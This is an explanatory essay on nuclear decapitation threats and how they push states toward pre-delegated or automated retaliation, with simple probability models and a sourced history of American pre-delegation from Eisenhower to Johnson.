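# Decapitation threats as a driver of automated and pre-delegated nuclear retaliation

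## What is a nuclear decapitation strike, and how can a state still retaliate after one?

A nuclear decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can order retaliation. If the strike succeeds, the state cannot use the missiles that survive in its silos and submarines, even with crews at their posts, because nobody with the authority to order a launch is alive and able to reach them.

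Nuclear deterrence depends on the attacker's belief that retaliation will follow, so a state that fears decapitation has reason to prepare for it in advance. It can authorise officers to launch without a fresh order, or build a system that passes on the order when the leaders no longer can, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. Both arrangements are controversial because the leaders give up some control over the weapons while they are still able to give orders themselves.

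### Attacking weapons and attacking command

The political scientist Peter Feaver, whose terms much of the field uses, distinguishes preemption, which destroys all or much of a nuclear force, from decapitation, which hits the centres that command it (summarised in Arceneaux 2015, *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*). A broader term, counter-command strike, covers any nuclear, conventional or cyber attack on the people, posts, sensors and links through which a state commands its nuclear forces. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out that almost every major American campaign since 1991 has opened with strikes on radars, military communications and leadership. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, the same opening could amount to decapitation even if Washington did not intend it.

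A nuclear command system has fewer critical targets than the arsenal it controls. Press estimates that a strike on American nuclear weapons in 2018 would have had to hit about 500 places: roughly 450 missile silos, a few dozen launch control centres, at least three airfields, two submarine bases and several warhead stores. Even then, submarines already at sea would have escaped. He puts the critical points of the American command system at a few dozen. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, similarly thought that a fair number of individual weapons would probably survive a dedicated attack, but that the organisations needed to manage them would not. He estimated that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to disable the other's command system, and that 1 percent was probably sufficient. Each side had about ten thousand strategic warheads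 at the time, so this range amounts to roughly 100 to 500 weapons.

These numbers are not very solid. Press offers an estimate, and Steinbruner acknowledges that the answer depends on whose figures one uses. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) puts the American system at more than 250 components. That is consistent with a few dozen critical ones only if most of the others back each other up, which outsiders can't check. But even 250 separate targets would be half the number of weapons present.

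Press argues that an attacker can succeed by delaying the victim's command system without destroying it, using some weapons to slow warning, decision or communications long enough for others to arrive and destroy the missiles. He adds that his own earlier models of disarming strikes counted only missiles, bombers and submarines, as is standard in the field, and so drew attention away from the command system, which may be weaker.

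### The chain from warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the usual name for the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to decide on nuclear use and transmit the order. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people picture a single dramatic decision by a head of state, when the decision is supposed to come at the end of a long process. The American version of that process is the best documented.

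Retaliation begins with detecting the attack. Infrared satellites pick up a missile within minutes of liftoff, and radars in the United States, Britain and Greenland then track it. If an attacker destroys the radars or the ground stations that receive the satellites' data, the victim may learn of the attack only from the explosions.

The next step is to assess whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is headed. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lists the posts involved, which include the North American air defence command, Strategic Command, and the Pentagon's command centre with its alternate and airborne backups. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, concluded that several critical functions, especially warning, had depended on too few facilities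 and that these were too vulnerable.

In the United States, the president alone then decides whether to launch. Blair (2020) notes in *Loose Cannons* that the launch protocol bypasses even the defence secretary. Hamre and colleagues put the time from a Soviet launch to impact at possibly as little as 15 minutes, and less for targets on the coast. Detection and assessment use up part of that time. If the president dies, the process stops until someone has identified and located a successor, which Hamre and colleagues thought might take a while.

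The decision goes out as an order, which must carry authentication codes so that crews can tell it from a forgery. At this stage an attacker can jam or cut the communication links, or kill whoever holds the codes. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion can also knock out electronics over a wide area. Hamre and colleagues judged that the American links in 1981 were tenuous and for the most part reliable in only one direction, so a commander could send an order and not know whether it had arrived.

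Last, the crews launch. To break the chain at this point, the attacker has to strike the weapons or the crews, which again means hitting 500 targets.

Losing its early-warning radars ruins a state's plan to fire before the enemy's missiles land, but does much less harm to a plan to retaliate afterwards. Both plans fail if the state loses its communication links to the launch crews.

### Always and never

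Giving crews everything they need to launch on their own would help a state retaliate after a decapitation strike, but it would also make unauthorised launches harder to prevent. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never otherwise, and most measures that help with one make the other harder. "Never" covers both accidents, such as those caused by faulty design or sloppy handling, and unauthorised use. Arceneaux, following Feaver, describes two kinds of unauthorised use: someone deliberately subverts the chain of command, or a field commander facing defeat decides that he can't wait for orders.

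Steinbruner describes the same conflict as one between negative control, which prevents unauthorised use, and positive control, which makes sure that real orders get through. Negative control dominates in peacetime. A state that kept this balance in a grave crisis could be decisively defeated by the loss of its central authorities, so armed forces plan to shift toward positive control as they go on alert. Steinbruner thought that part of this shift would happen spontaneously at low levels of the organisation, and that nobody could know its full effects in advance.

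In his 1992 article *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, Feaver built a general framework for how new nuclear states would handle the problem, relying on deduction because reliable data on their systems were scarce. The framework ranges from assertive control, which keeps the ability to launch at the top, to delegative control, which spreads it downward. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) links each type of control to what happens when forces lose contact with the leadership. Under assertive control the force is fail-safe, meaning that it does not launch. This leaves a state under attack unable to retaliate, and Narang also speaks of a force that fails impotent. Under delegative control the force is fail-deadly, meaning that the loss of contact makes launch possible or certain.

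Arceneaux points out that people who use these terms usually assume civilians are in charge, which was not true of Pakistan for most of its nuclear history. Narang, who has used the two categories extensively himself, now thinks they are misleading, because every state hands over the ability to launch at some point and the useful question is when. A state can keep very tight control of its weapons in peacetime and loosen it within days of a crisis.

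He also separates ability from authority, and a lot depends on keeping them apart. An officer may hold a weapon that will fire without having permission to fire it. He may also have permission and face a permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon. (Narang notes that even these locks only delay use by a determined holder.)

### Five answers

A threatened state can begin by protecting its command system. It can bury command posts, duplicate them or keep them moving; Hamre and colleagues estimated the cost of a fleet of vans that would drive around at random and in secret. The United States has also kept command posts in aircraft since the early 1960s, though these need runways and support equipment that might not survive an attack. These measures are meant to let the state ride out an attack, which means that it absorbs the first strike and its leader still makes the final decision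 on retaliation afterwards, when the damage is visible.

The United States could have afforded to improve its communications considerably. The most ambitious package that Hamre and colleagues examined would have cost an additional $3.9 billion over ten years, when the country expected to spend more than $130 billion on strategic forces over five. Feaver and Geers argue in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that communications able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if anyone could build them at all, and they may be right about that standard.

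Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles and before they land. The leader again makes the last decision, but has only minutes to do so and must rely on sensor data. The idea is nearly as old as the long-range missile. In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner explained that early detection would let the United States fire its missiles before the enemy could destroy them, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The first big warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice. Launch on warning works against a decapitation strike only if the leader lives long enough to use the warning. Hamre and colleagues observed that more investment in warning would give a president more information but no more time.

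With devolution, launch authority passes to a successor once the leader is dead or out of contact, and the successor makes the final decision. The line of succession in American law runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war. They use "devolution" only for a faster line that runs from the defence secretary into the military, and they doubt that civilian leaders would accept it or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. Either line can produce what they call "multiple presidents" if contact with someone higher up is restored and then lost again.

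In pre-delegation, a leader authorizes named subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The subordinate makes the final decision, because he judges whether the conditions hold. The leader keeps the office, however, and can take back control if communications return. Feaver and Geers like that pre-delegation is legally tidier than devolution, lets the leader choose how tight the conditions are, and costs almost nothing.

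An officer with pre-delegated authority must be able to act when all contact with the capital is gone, so he must already hold everything that a valid launch order requires. A lock that needed a code from the capital would stop him from retaliating. As Feaver and Geers point out, this also means he can make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. The state relies on his integrity, and on its care in choosing and checking such officers, to prevent this. The leader must also decide how far down the authority goes and how much to say about it in public. Revealing something about the arrangement helps deter an attacker, but revealing too much would help him defeat the system.

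The remaining option is automated retaliation, in which machines carry out one or more of the steps between detecting an attack and launching. Who makes the last decision depends on which steps are automated.

### What "automated" can mean

The word covers at least four arrangements, and people keep less of the work in each than in the one before.

1. A machine relays an order that a person has already given. A command missile does this: it carries a radio transmitter and broadcasts launch orders in flight, in case the ordinary links are gone. Cortino and Murphy date the American one, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, to 1961. The leader has made the last decision, even if he is dead by the time the crews hear it.
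2. Machines detect an attack and assess it, and a person then has a few minutes to approve a response.
3. A machine checks for set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and silence from the capital, and then releases the means of launch to a crew. The crew makes the last decision.
4. A machine detects, decides and launches. No person decides anything after the attack begins, and the last human decision was to switch the machine on.

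A crew that gains the ability to launch when contact fails and a machine that launches automatically are both fail-deadly, but they are very different because the crew can still decide not to launch. Writers do not always distinguish between them. Cortino and Murphy use "autonomous" command and control to mean a system that carries out operations without human input. Feaver and Geers see "some level of automaticity" in pre-delegation, where an officer makes the decision, and compare it both to the interlocking mobilisations of the First World War and to the Soviet "Dead Hand", the popular name for Perimeter. A claim that a state has "automated" its retaliation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which steps are left to people.

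Approval within minutes is the awkward case because a human formally decides, but Cold War critics of launch on warning questioned how much that decision would be worth. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* quotes Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, who feared malfunctions however much the equipment improved: "I don't think the fate of the world should depend on computers." Shanahan has a similar, more recent worry. He considers a ban on machines that launch by themselves relatively easy to write. He is more troubled by software that shapes what leaders believe is happening, because people under extreme stress tend to trust machines too much, and those leaders may not know that software contributed to what they are reading.

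## Why would a threat to leaders and command push a state toward pre-delegation or automation?

Pre-delegation and automated retaliation both take some control of the weapons away from a leader, and leaders rarely give up control without a reason. The claim that fear of decapitation can persuade them to do it comes mostly from American writing of the 1980s. In his 1981 article *Nuclear Decapitation*, quoted in Edelman's *The Three-Body Problem* (2026), John Steinbruner called command vulnerability "the most significant problem of modern strategic forces". Blair (1985), in *Strategic Command and Control*, observed that American strategists had focused for twenty-five years on the strength and survival of the weapons and had given much less attention to the system that directs them. Paul Bracken, in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), and Blair again, in *The Logic of Accidental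 Nuclear War* (1993), worried that command systems under pressure could help start a war nobody had chosen. Feaver examined the problem in new nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*.

Put together, this work gives an argument with six premises:

1. Deterrence depends on the enemy's expectation of retaliation, and surviving weapons add to that expectation only if somebody can order their use.
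2. An enemy can disable the command system with far fewer weapons than it would need to destroy the arsenal.
3. It can do so before the leader has given an order.
4. If crews may fire only on a fresh order from the leader, a successful decapitation strike therefore lets the enemy escape retaliation, and in a crisis that prospect might tempt it to attack.
5. The leader can close this gap by authorising officers in advance or by building machinery that acts when he no longer can.
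6. Doing so is quicker and cheaper than making the command system safe.

The conclusion is that leaders who believe they face such a threat become more likely to pre-delegate or automate.

Numerical estimates support the claim that command is the easier target. Steinbruner's 1 percent came to about 100 warheads counting only a superpower's strategic weapons, or roughly 230 to 400 counting its whole stockpile. Grier, in *Strategic command and control, redefining the nuclear threat*, wrote that perhaps as few as 250 Soviet warheads might effectively destroy American nuclear command. But Steinbruner was thinking mainly of what he called managerial coherence, the ability to direct the forces as a whole. A state could lose that and still get an order through to a submarine or two, so an enemy hoping to prevent any retaliation would probably need a more thorough attack than Steinbruner's figure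 implies. Edelman takes the threat to command very seriously, but he cites a 2025 article by James Acton which argues that the danger to American command is manageable.

The argument that leaders will pre-delegate or automate is weaker than the argument that they can. Feaver's framework is deductive, so it can suggest what a frightened leader should do but can't confirm that any leader did it.

### A simple model

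Suppose that a fixed number of weapons survives the first strike. Let *d* be the chance that the attack cuts off command before anyone sends a launch order. Let *g* be the chance that, when this happens, a delegated or automatic release then works. The probability of retaliation is

R = (1 − d) + d × g

The part in brackets covers attacks in which the order gets out as usual, and d × g covers those in which it doesn't but the officers or machines launch anyway.

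In this example with invented numbers, a state starts with d = 0.1 and no delegation (g = 0), so R = 0.9. Its enemy then deploys a faster and more accurate missile, which raises d to 0.6. With g still at 0, R falls to 0.4, although the state has lost no weapons. If the leader sets up a delegated or automatic release with g = 0.7, R recovers to 0.4 + 0.42 = 0.82. The leader could instead reach 0.82 by protecting the command system well enough to lower d to 0.18, and nobody else would need the authority to launch.

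Delegation adds d × g to the chance of retaliation, so a state gains more from delegating as the threat grows. With g = 0.7, delegation would have raised R by only 7 percentage points before the new missile arrived, from 0.9 to 0.97. Afterwards, it raises R by 42 points.

Delegation also makes protection look less worthwhile. If the state has not delegated, cutting d from 0.6 to 0.18 adds 42 points to R. If it has already delegated, with g = 0.7, the same building programme adds less than 13 points, raising R from 0.82 to about 0.95. A government that has delegated will therefore find it harder to justify spending on protection, which is more expensive, and this might be one reason delegation lasts.

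The value of g depends on whether an officer survives the attack, realises that the leadership is gone, has working weapons and links to them, and is willing to fire. If each of these has an independent 0.9 chance, g is about 0.66. A machine that removed the officer's choice would raise g to about 0.73, which with d = 0.6 would add only 4 percentage points to R. On these numbers, a state can get most of the benefit of full automation while leaving the last decision to a person. Full automation would add more if the state expected its officers to refuse or none to survive.

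Deterrence also depends on the enemy's estimate of R, which may be far from its true value. An enemy who has never heard of the arrangement will still estimate R at 0.4.

A 40 percent chance of losing its cities to retaliation (R = 0.4) would deter a government in an ordinary year, but it might not deter one that expects war. Suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance that the other side will attack, and expects the same losses from that attack as from retaliation. Striking first then carries a 40 percent chance of disaster and waiting carries a 50 percent chance, so striking looks slightly better. If R is 0.82, striking carries an 82 percent chance of disaster, and waiting looks much better. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack at only 1 percent, waiting is far better at either value of R.

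The argument that decapitation threats push states toward pre-delegation or automation is about grave crises. Steinbruner wrote in 1986 that both superpowers had every reason to avoid war and knew it, but that a threat to the coherence of their forces gave each a powerful incentive to start one if it judged that the threat could no longer be avoided. Edelman calls decapitation probably the only imaginable route to decisive victory in a nuclear war, "however slight" the possibility. A leader who fears that his enemy thinks this way will want the probability of retaliation to look high when tempers are worst.

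### What delegation costs

Ashton Carter (1985) summarized negative control as "Do not shoot until told". Under pre-delegation, an officer receives authority to shoot in advance and must judge whether the time has come to use it.

A crew with pre-delegated launch authority can launch by mistake. Narang and Panda (2017), in *Command and Control in North Korea*, describe a crew that loses contact with the capital during a conventional war. The crew can't tell whether the enemy has killed the leadership or only jammed the radio, and it knows that its missiles might not survive if it waits. Every measure that makes crews readier to launch when they lose contact also raises the chance that they launch while the leadership is still alive. An automated system faces the same ambiguity in its sensor data.

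Crises make errors more likely at every level, including near the top. Steinbruner recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American reconnaissance aircraft entered Soviet airspace without authorisation, and the navy ran extensive operations against submarines without the prior knowledge of the president's crisis committee. Neither episode did serious harm, and he says they may have helped to settle the crisis, but he attributes some of this to luck. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues more generally that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side formally crosses an established red line.

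Delegation adds a chance *m* of a mistaken or unauthorised launch. If such a launch is as bad as an enemy attack, delegation is worthwhile only when it reduces the chance of attack by more than *m*. The numbers in the table are again invented. "Delegation" means raising *g* from 0 to 0.7, and *d* is 0.6 except in the last row.

| Situation | Chance of attack without delegation | Chance of attack with delegation | Added risk m | Total risk with delegation | Better choice |
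|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave crisis, reliable officers and sensors | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.5% | Delegate |
| Grave crisis, crews cut off and under fire | 5% | 2% | 4% | 6% | Don't |
| Quiet year | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.24% | Don't |
| Grave crisis, command already well protected (d = 0.1) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% | Don't |

Delegation comes out ahead in only one row, and even there protecting command would do better. Protection would give the same R of 0.82, and so presumably the same 2 percent chance of attack, without the extra half a point that delegation adds. A leader should therefore delegate only when short of the time or money to protect command.

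The rows for the quiet year and the crisis with reliable officers suggest keeping control tight in peacetime and handing out authority when a crisis begins, as Narang thinks some states may do. This compromise gives no protection against a surprise attack, and the enemy may notice the change and read it as preparation for a first strike. Leaders also overestimate how quietly they can make such changes. During the Middle East war of 1973, American officials ordered a military alert as a secret diplomatic signal. According to Steinbruner, American forces could not be put on alert without the public finding out, and the attempt showed how little those officials knew about what they were ordering.

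Counting a mistaken launch as equal to an enemy attack is crude because, as Feaver and Geers point out, the type of weapon matters. A nuclear-tipped air defence missile is useful only if it is fired very quickly, and an American one would have exploded mostly over the United States and Canada. An offensive missile lands on the enemy's territory and creates far more pressure to escalate. The case for pre-delegation is much stronger for defensive weapons, so a leader who delegates authority over them has not necessarily accepted the argument for delegating offensive ones.

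### When the argument applies

A decapitation threat can push leaders toward pre-delegation or automation only if they believe in it, and for long periods they may have no estimate of the danger. Edelman finds that senior American officials paid attention to nuclear command only now and then during the Cold War, and that its weakness tended to surprise them when they did. The American command system had already been vulnerable for years when Ronald Reagan watched an exercise in the White House in March 1982. Red dots, each a simulated Soviet strike, spread until they covered the map of the United States. Thomas Reed, a member of his staff, wrote in his memoirs that the exercises helped convince Reagan that the country needed procedures and hardware to keep the government working after a decapitation strike.

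Warning also has to be too short for the leader to act on it. With several hours' notice, he could leave the capital, brief a successor or give conditional orders for the attack he expects, and d would stay low. Fifteen minutes may be enough only to give an order. He might then prefer launch on warning, which lets him keep the decision, so short warning alone doesn't necessarily lead to delegation. Delegation becomes more attractive as the expected warning approaches zero, or if he thinks the first weapon will hit him.

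The argument also requires that protecting the command system be impossible or too slow. Blair examined the same weakness as Steinbruner, but his conclusion was the opposite of the argument's. He wanted near-term improvements so that the system would survive a Soviet first strike and could retaliate promptly. In the long term, he wanted the United States to be able to delay its retaliation by at least 24 hours. A command system that can wait a day has little need to let officers launch when they lose contact with their leaders. Hermann, writing in the mid-1980s on crises between the superpowers, reported general agreement among experts that stability would improve if both sides were confident their command systems could survive an attack.

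Protecting leaders and command systems takes years and attracts little support. In 1978 William Odom, a military aide in the Carter White House, explained in a memorandum that money for command systems was hard to find because it came out of the armed services' own budgets, and they did not want to give up aircraft and ships for it. Lyndon Johnson had earlier cancelled a deep underground shelter for senior officials. Edelman concludes that the lack of sustained attention from top leaders delayed a more survivable American system by decades. By contrast, a president can sign a pre-delegation order in an afternoon. This speed seems to me a stronger reason for pre-delegation than its lower cost, at least for a country as rich as the United States.

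The leader must also trust the people or machine that will act in his place. Even loyal officers may not want what he wants. Feaver and Geers suggest that officers may favour using nuclear weapons, even on allied soil, to save their forces or hold territory, while civilians may accept military losses to keep a war from escalating. A machine has no such preferences, but its designers must foresee conditions that nobody has experienced, and they can't test it under those conditions.

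### Why a leader may refuse to delegate

A dictator might worry less about a mistaken launch than about being overthrown. To pre-delegate, he has to name officers who will control the country's most powerful weapons if he dies or disappears, and officers with that control are well placed to take over the state.

Long (2017), in *The Rorschach Test of New Nuclear Powers*, uses Soviet history to explain why leaders might resist pre-delegation. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, ran the early Soviet bomb programme, and from the start the Communist Party avoided giving commanders authority in advance, with the possible exception of nuclear torpedoes. Soviet leaders explicitly and repeatedly rejected pre-delegation to the local commander before and during the Cuban missile crisis. Long cites a hypothesis from Stephen Meyer, an analyst of Soviet nuclear forces, that an officer with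 standing authority to launch after the leader's death might appear to have a claim to succeed him, even if the leader died of natural causes. In a succession struggle, that could help the military carry out what Long calls a "soft" coup.

Pre-delegation usually lets officers act when the leader is dead or out of contact. This makes the problem worse, because plotters can create that condition themselves by arresting him and cutting his telephone lines.

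In the model's terms, the leader adds his own risk of losing power to m. Suppose that delegation would lower the chance of an enemy attack in a crisis by 3 percentage points and raise the chance of a mistaken launch by half a point. The country would gain, but if delegation also raised the chance of a coup by 3 points, a leader who dreads a coup as much as a nuclear attack would refuse.

Long shows that the Soviet Union was extremely vulnerable when it refused to pre-delegate. Carl Kaysen, a former White House official, later recalled that in 1961 the United States could have made sure, "with rather a high level of confidence", that the Soviets could not launch a really serious attack on America. But his recollection is mostly about Soviet weapons. Pre-delegation can't help much if the missiles have already been destroyed, so Soviet leaders had less to gain from it than the word "vulnerable"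 suggests. Meyer's explanation for the refusal is also a hypothesis about motives. He wrote that the leadership *apparently* feared losing political control more than a surprise attack.

The objection has less force in Pakistan, where the army dominates politics, because, as Long points out, generals who delegate to other officers put no civilian ruler at risk. Delegation is riskier for a party or family that fears its own army. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) develops a general theory based on India, Pakistan and Britain, in which command arrangements depend on the combination of a stronger adversary nearby, domestic threats to the regime, and the autonomy of the armed forces. Only the first factor resembles a fear of decapitation, and it is broader.

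A leader who fears decapitation but distrusts his officers still has to deal with the threat. He may protect himself better, or he may turn to automation, since machines can't seize power. Long interprets the Soviet Perimeter system as an attempt to use technology to avoid delegation. The leader may also decide to launch early, while he still can. Narang and Panda expect that a leader who insists on keeping control but has poor communications would have to launch near the start of a war. For everyone else, an early launch could be the worst of these outcomes, and a researcher who looked only for pre-delegation orders would miss this possibility.

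### What would count against the argument

The argument makes claims about causes, so the order of events is a good place to check it. Three patterns would weaken it:

- Delegation before the threat. If a leader pre-delegated when no enemy could reach his capital quickly, he had another reason. He may have had poor communications with distant forces, weapons that were useful only for a few minutes, or generals he couldn't refuse. The date to look for is when leaders began to fear a decapitation strike, since they may act years before the enemy's missile is in service.
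- Threat without delegation. If leaders believed that an enemy could decapitate them and still kept the launch decision to themselves, fear was not enough on its own. Good protection or fear of a coup could explain the refusal. But these excuses are available for almost any case, so they need evidence of their own, such as a command system that worked in exercises or a record of purges. Otherwise no refusal could ever count against the argument.
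- Delegation that outlasts the threat. If the danger recedes and the arrangement stays, habit or military interest may be keeping it alive. This says less about why leaders adopted it in the first place. It does mean that a delegation still in force is poor evidence of a present fear.

Timing can also suggest a link that does not exist. States that face new enemy missiles usually acquire new weapons, generals and budgets at around the same time, and any of these might lead to delegation. A document in which a leader or his advisers give decapitation as the reason is much stronger evidence than a coincidence of dates. It is stronger still if they wrote it for each other and not for the enemy, because a government has good reason to advertise a deadly response even if it has never arranged one.

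Secrecy makes it especially hard to establish that a state refused to delegate. Feaver and Geers describe the American record as murky and full of holes, even though it is the most open of any nuclear state's. A country that seems to have lived under threat without delegating may have done so through secret orders.

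## Did fear of decapitation lead the United States and Britain to pre-delegate?

Fear of decapitation explains part of what the United States and Britain delegated. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, partly in case a Soviet attack left nobody able to reach him. The same authority covered bombers approaching the American coast and armies overrunning West Germany, because a call to Washington might take too long. Britain delegated less and did so later, and fear for the prime minister's survival explains more of its delegation.

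### What Eisenhower authorised

Eisenhower began pre-delegation with air defence. On 18 April 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, its territories and its coastal air defence zones, according to *92. Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. American war plans came to include thousands of air defence weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The need for speed was reason enough for this delegation, even when the president was alive and available.

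On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower signed a much broader authorisation, which added provisions for attacks from the sea, attacks by "Sino-Soviet Bloc" forces on American troops abroad, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The retaliation provision reflected fear of losing the president. A week earlier, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack prevented communication with the president.

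The authorisation had no effect until the Pentagon had written detailed instructions and the State Department and Eisenhower had approved them, which took two and a half years. Dulles feared that the instructions would leak to allies, who might then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower worried more about loose wording. In a 2001 collection of the documents, the archive's analyst William Burr writes that Eisenhower objected at a June 1958 meeting that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

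Lay also found loose wording in the draft of August 1958. Under the draft, a single submarine trying to slip into a major American harbour counted as an attack. Commanders could also strike attacking forces inside the Soviet bloc, which with long-range weapons could amount to retaliation against the Soviet Union itself.

Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959, and they went to the commanders of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. In the SAC version, published by the State Department as *219. Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave as their reason "the fact that communications may be disrupted by an attack". The president would order retaliation himself unless he and the Pentagon could no longer communicate. Even then, someone had to authenticate the nuclear attack through procedures the president had approved.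 The authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach him or a successor.

On its face this ruled out launch on warning by the SAC commander alone, although censors have removed most of the detailed conditions. The version the department published as *220. Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. He could therefore call back part of a delegated strike, which is impossible with missiles.

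The instructions for American forces in Europe mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attack. Burr points out that the European commander could have started a nuclear war on his own authority if Soviet bloc armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it. NATO planned at the time to use nuclear weapons early in any big war in central Europe, so he had reason to accept it even without a fear of decapitation.

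### How much of it concerned a missing president

Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised it that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). This table follows Bundy's summary, except for the last column, which is an interpretation.

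| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack | Main reason for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not if the delay would stop him preventing it | Military targets in the air or at sea | Speed |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would stop him preventing it | Military targets in the air or at sea | Speed |
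| Nuclear attack that has hit the US | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union | President dead or out of contact |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, as far as the survival of his command allows | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union | Speed, and lost contact |

Retaliation for an attack on the United States was the only pre-delegated use of nuclear weapons that clearly addressed a decapitation strike. It was also by far the most destructive use and had the strictest conditions. Presidents gave commanders the most freedom to use weapons that would explode in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces.

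Bundy had a political reason to write the summary. Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate, had spoken publicly about delegated nuclear authority, and Johnson had denied that any existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record, according to the National Security Archive. A president who wanted delegation to deter Moscow would hardly have denied it, which makes the reasons in the secret papers more believable. The denial also meant that Soviet leaders could only guess whether killing the president would prevent retaliation.

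### Kennedy's inheritance and Johnson's changes

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower had an aide show Kennedy the satchel of emergency documents. Eisenhower also telephoned for a trial run of the helicopters, which arrived in exactly five minutes, the aide noted in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961). Eisenhower was evidently relying on escape as well as delegation.

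Bundy wanted Kennedy to reconsider the delegation, and warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you" (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998). Kennedy did not change the instructions, so they were in force during the Berlin and Cuban crises.

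His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had similar doubts. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to launch. Fourteen months later he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions anyway, and the available papers don't explain why.

The clearest statement that delegation was meant to cover decapitation is in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (October 1968). Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson that the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, applied if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". Their purpose was to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command.

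Clifford was asking for changes because the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked, whichever of them was responsible and even if the attack was small or accidental. (Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union, so either he simplified or the orders had changed.) The changes would let commanders strike one country without the other and limit their response, and would have them answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told Johnson that the old arrangement "was dangerous". The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

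Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, calls the earlier response "automatic", but an officer still had to order it and could not choose its size or target.

The instructions issued that November also passed a commander's "personal authority" to someone else if the commander died. An enemy would therefore have had to kill or isolate several layers of people to be safe from retaliation.

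Much less is known about pre-delegation after Johnson. Burr found nothing to show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version. Bruce Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed; the White House declined to comment. In 2001, a Pentagon representative apparently opposed releasing Eisenhower's instructions in full because some of the text related to current war plans. That may mean some delegated authority remained, but the text could have related to other parts of the plans.

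### Locks for subordinates and a rocket for orders

Presidents let a few senior commanders keep their advance authority but tightened control over everyone below them. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered permissive action links, or coded locks, for American nuclear weapons in NATO. These weapons were scattered across allied countries, and allied troops held some of them, so officials feared that someone would seize or fire one without permission. Dated papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* show that by August 1963 officials were considering a similar lock for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

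Locks and pre-delegation can coexist if the senior commander holds the codes. He can then act after Washington is destroyed, while a battery captain in Germany can't act without him. But locks prevent unauthorized use only if their codes stay secret. Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later wrote that SAC had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

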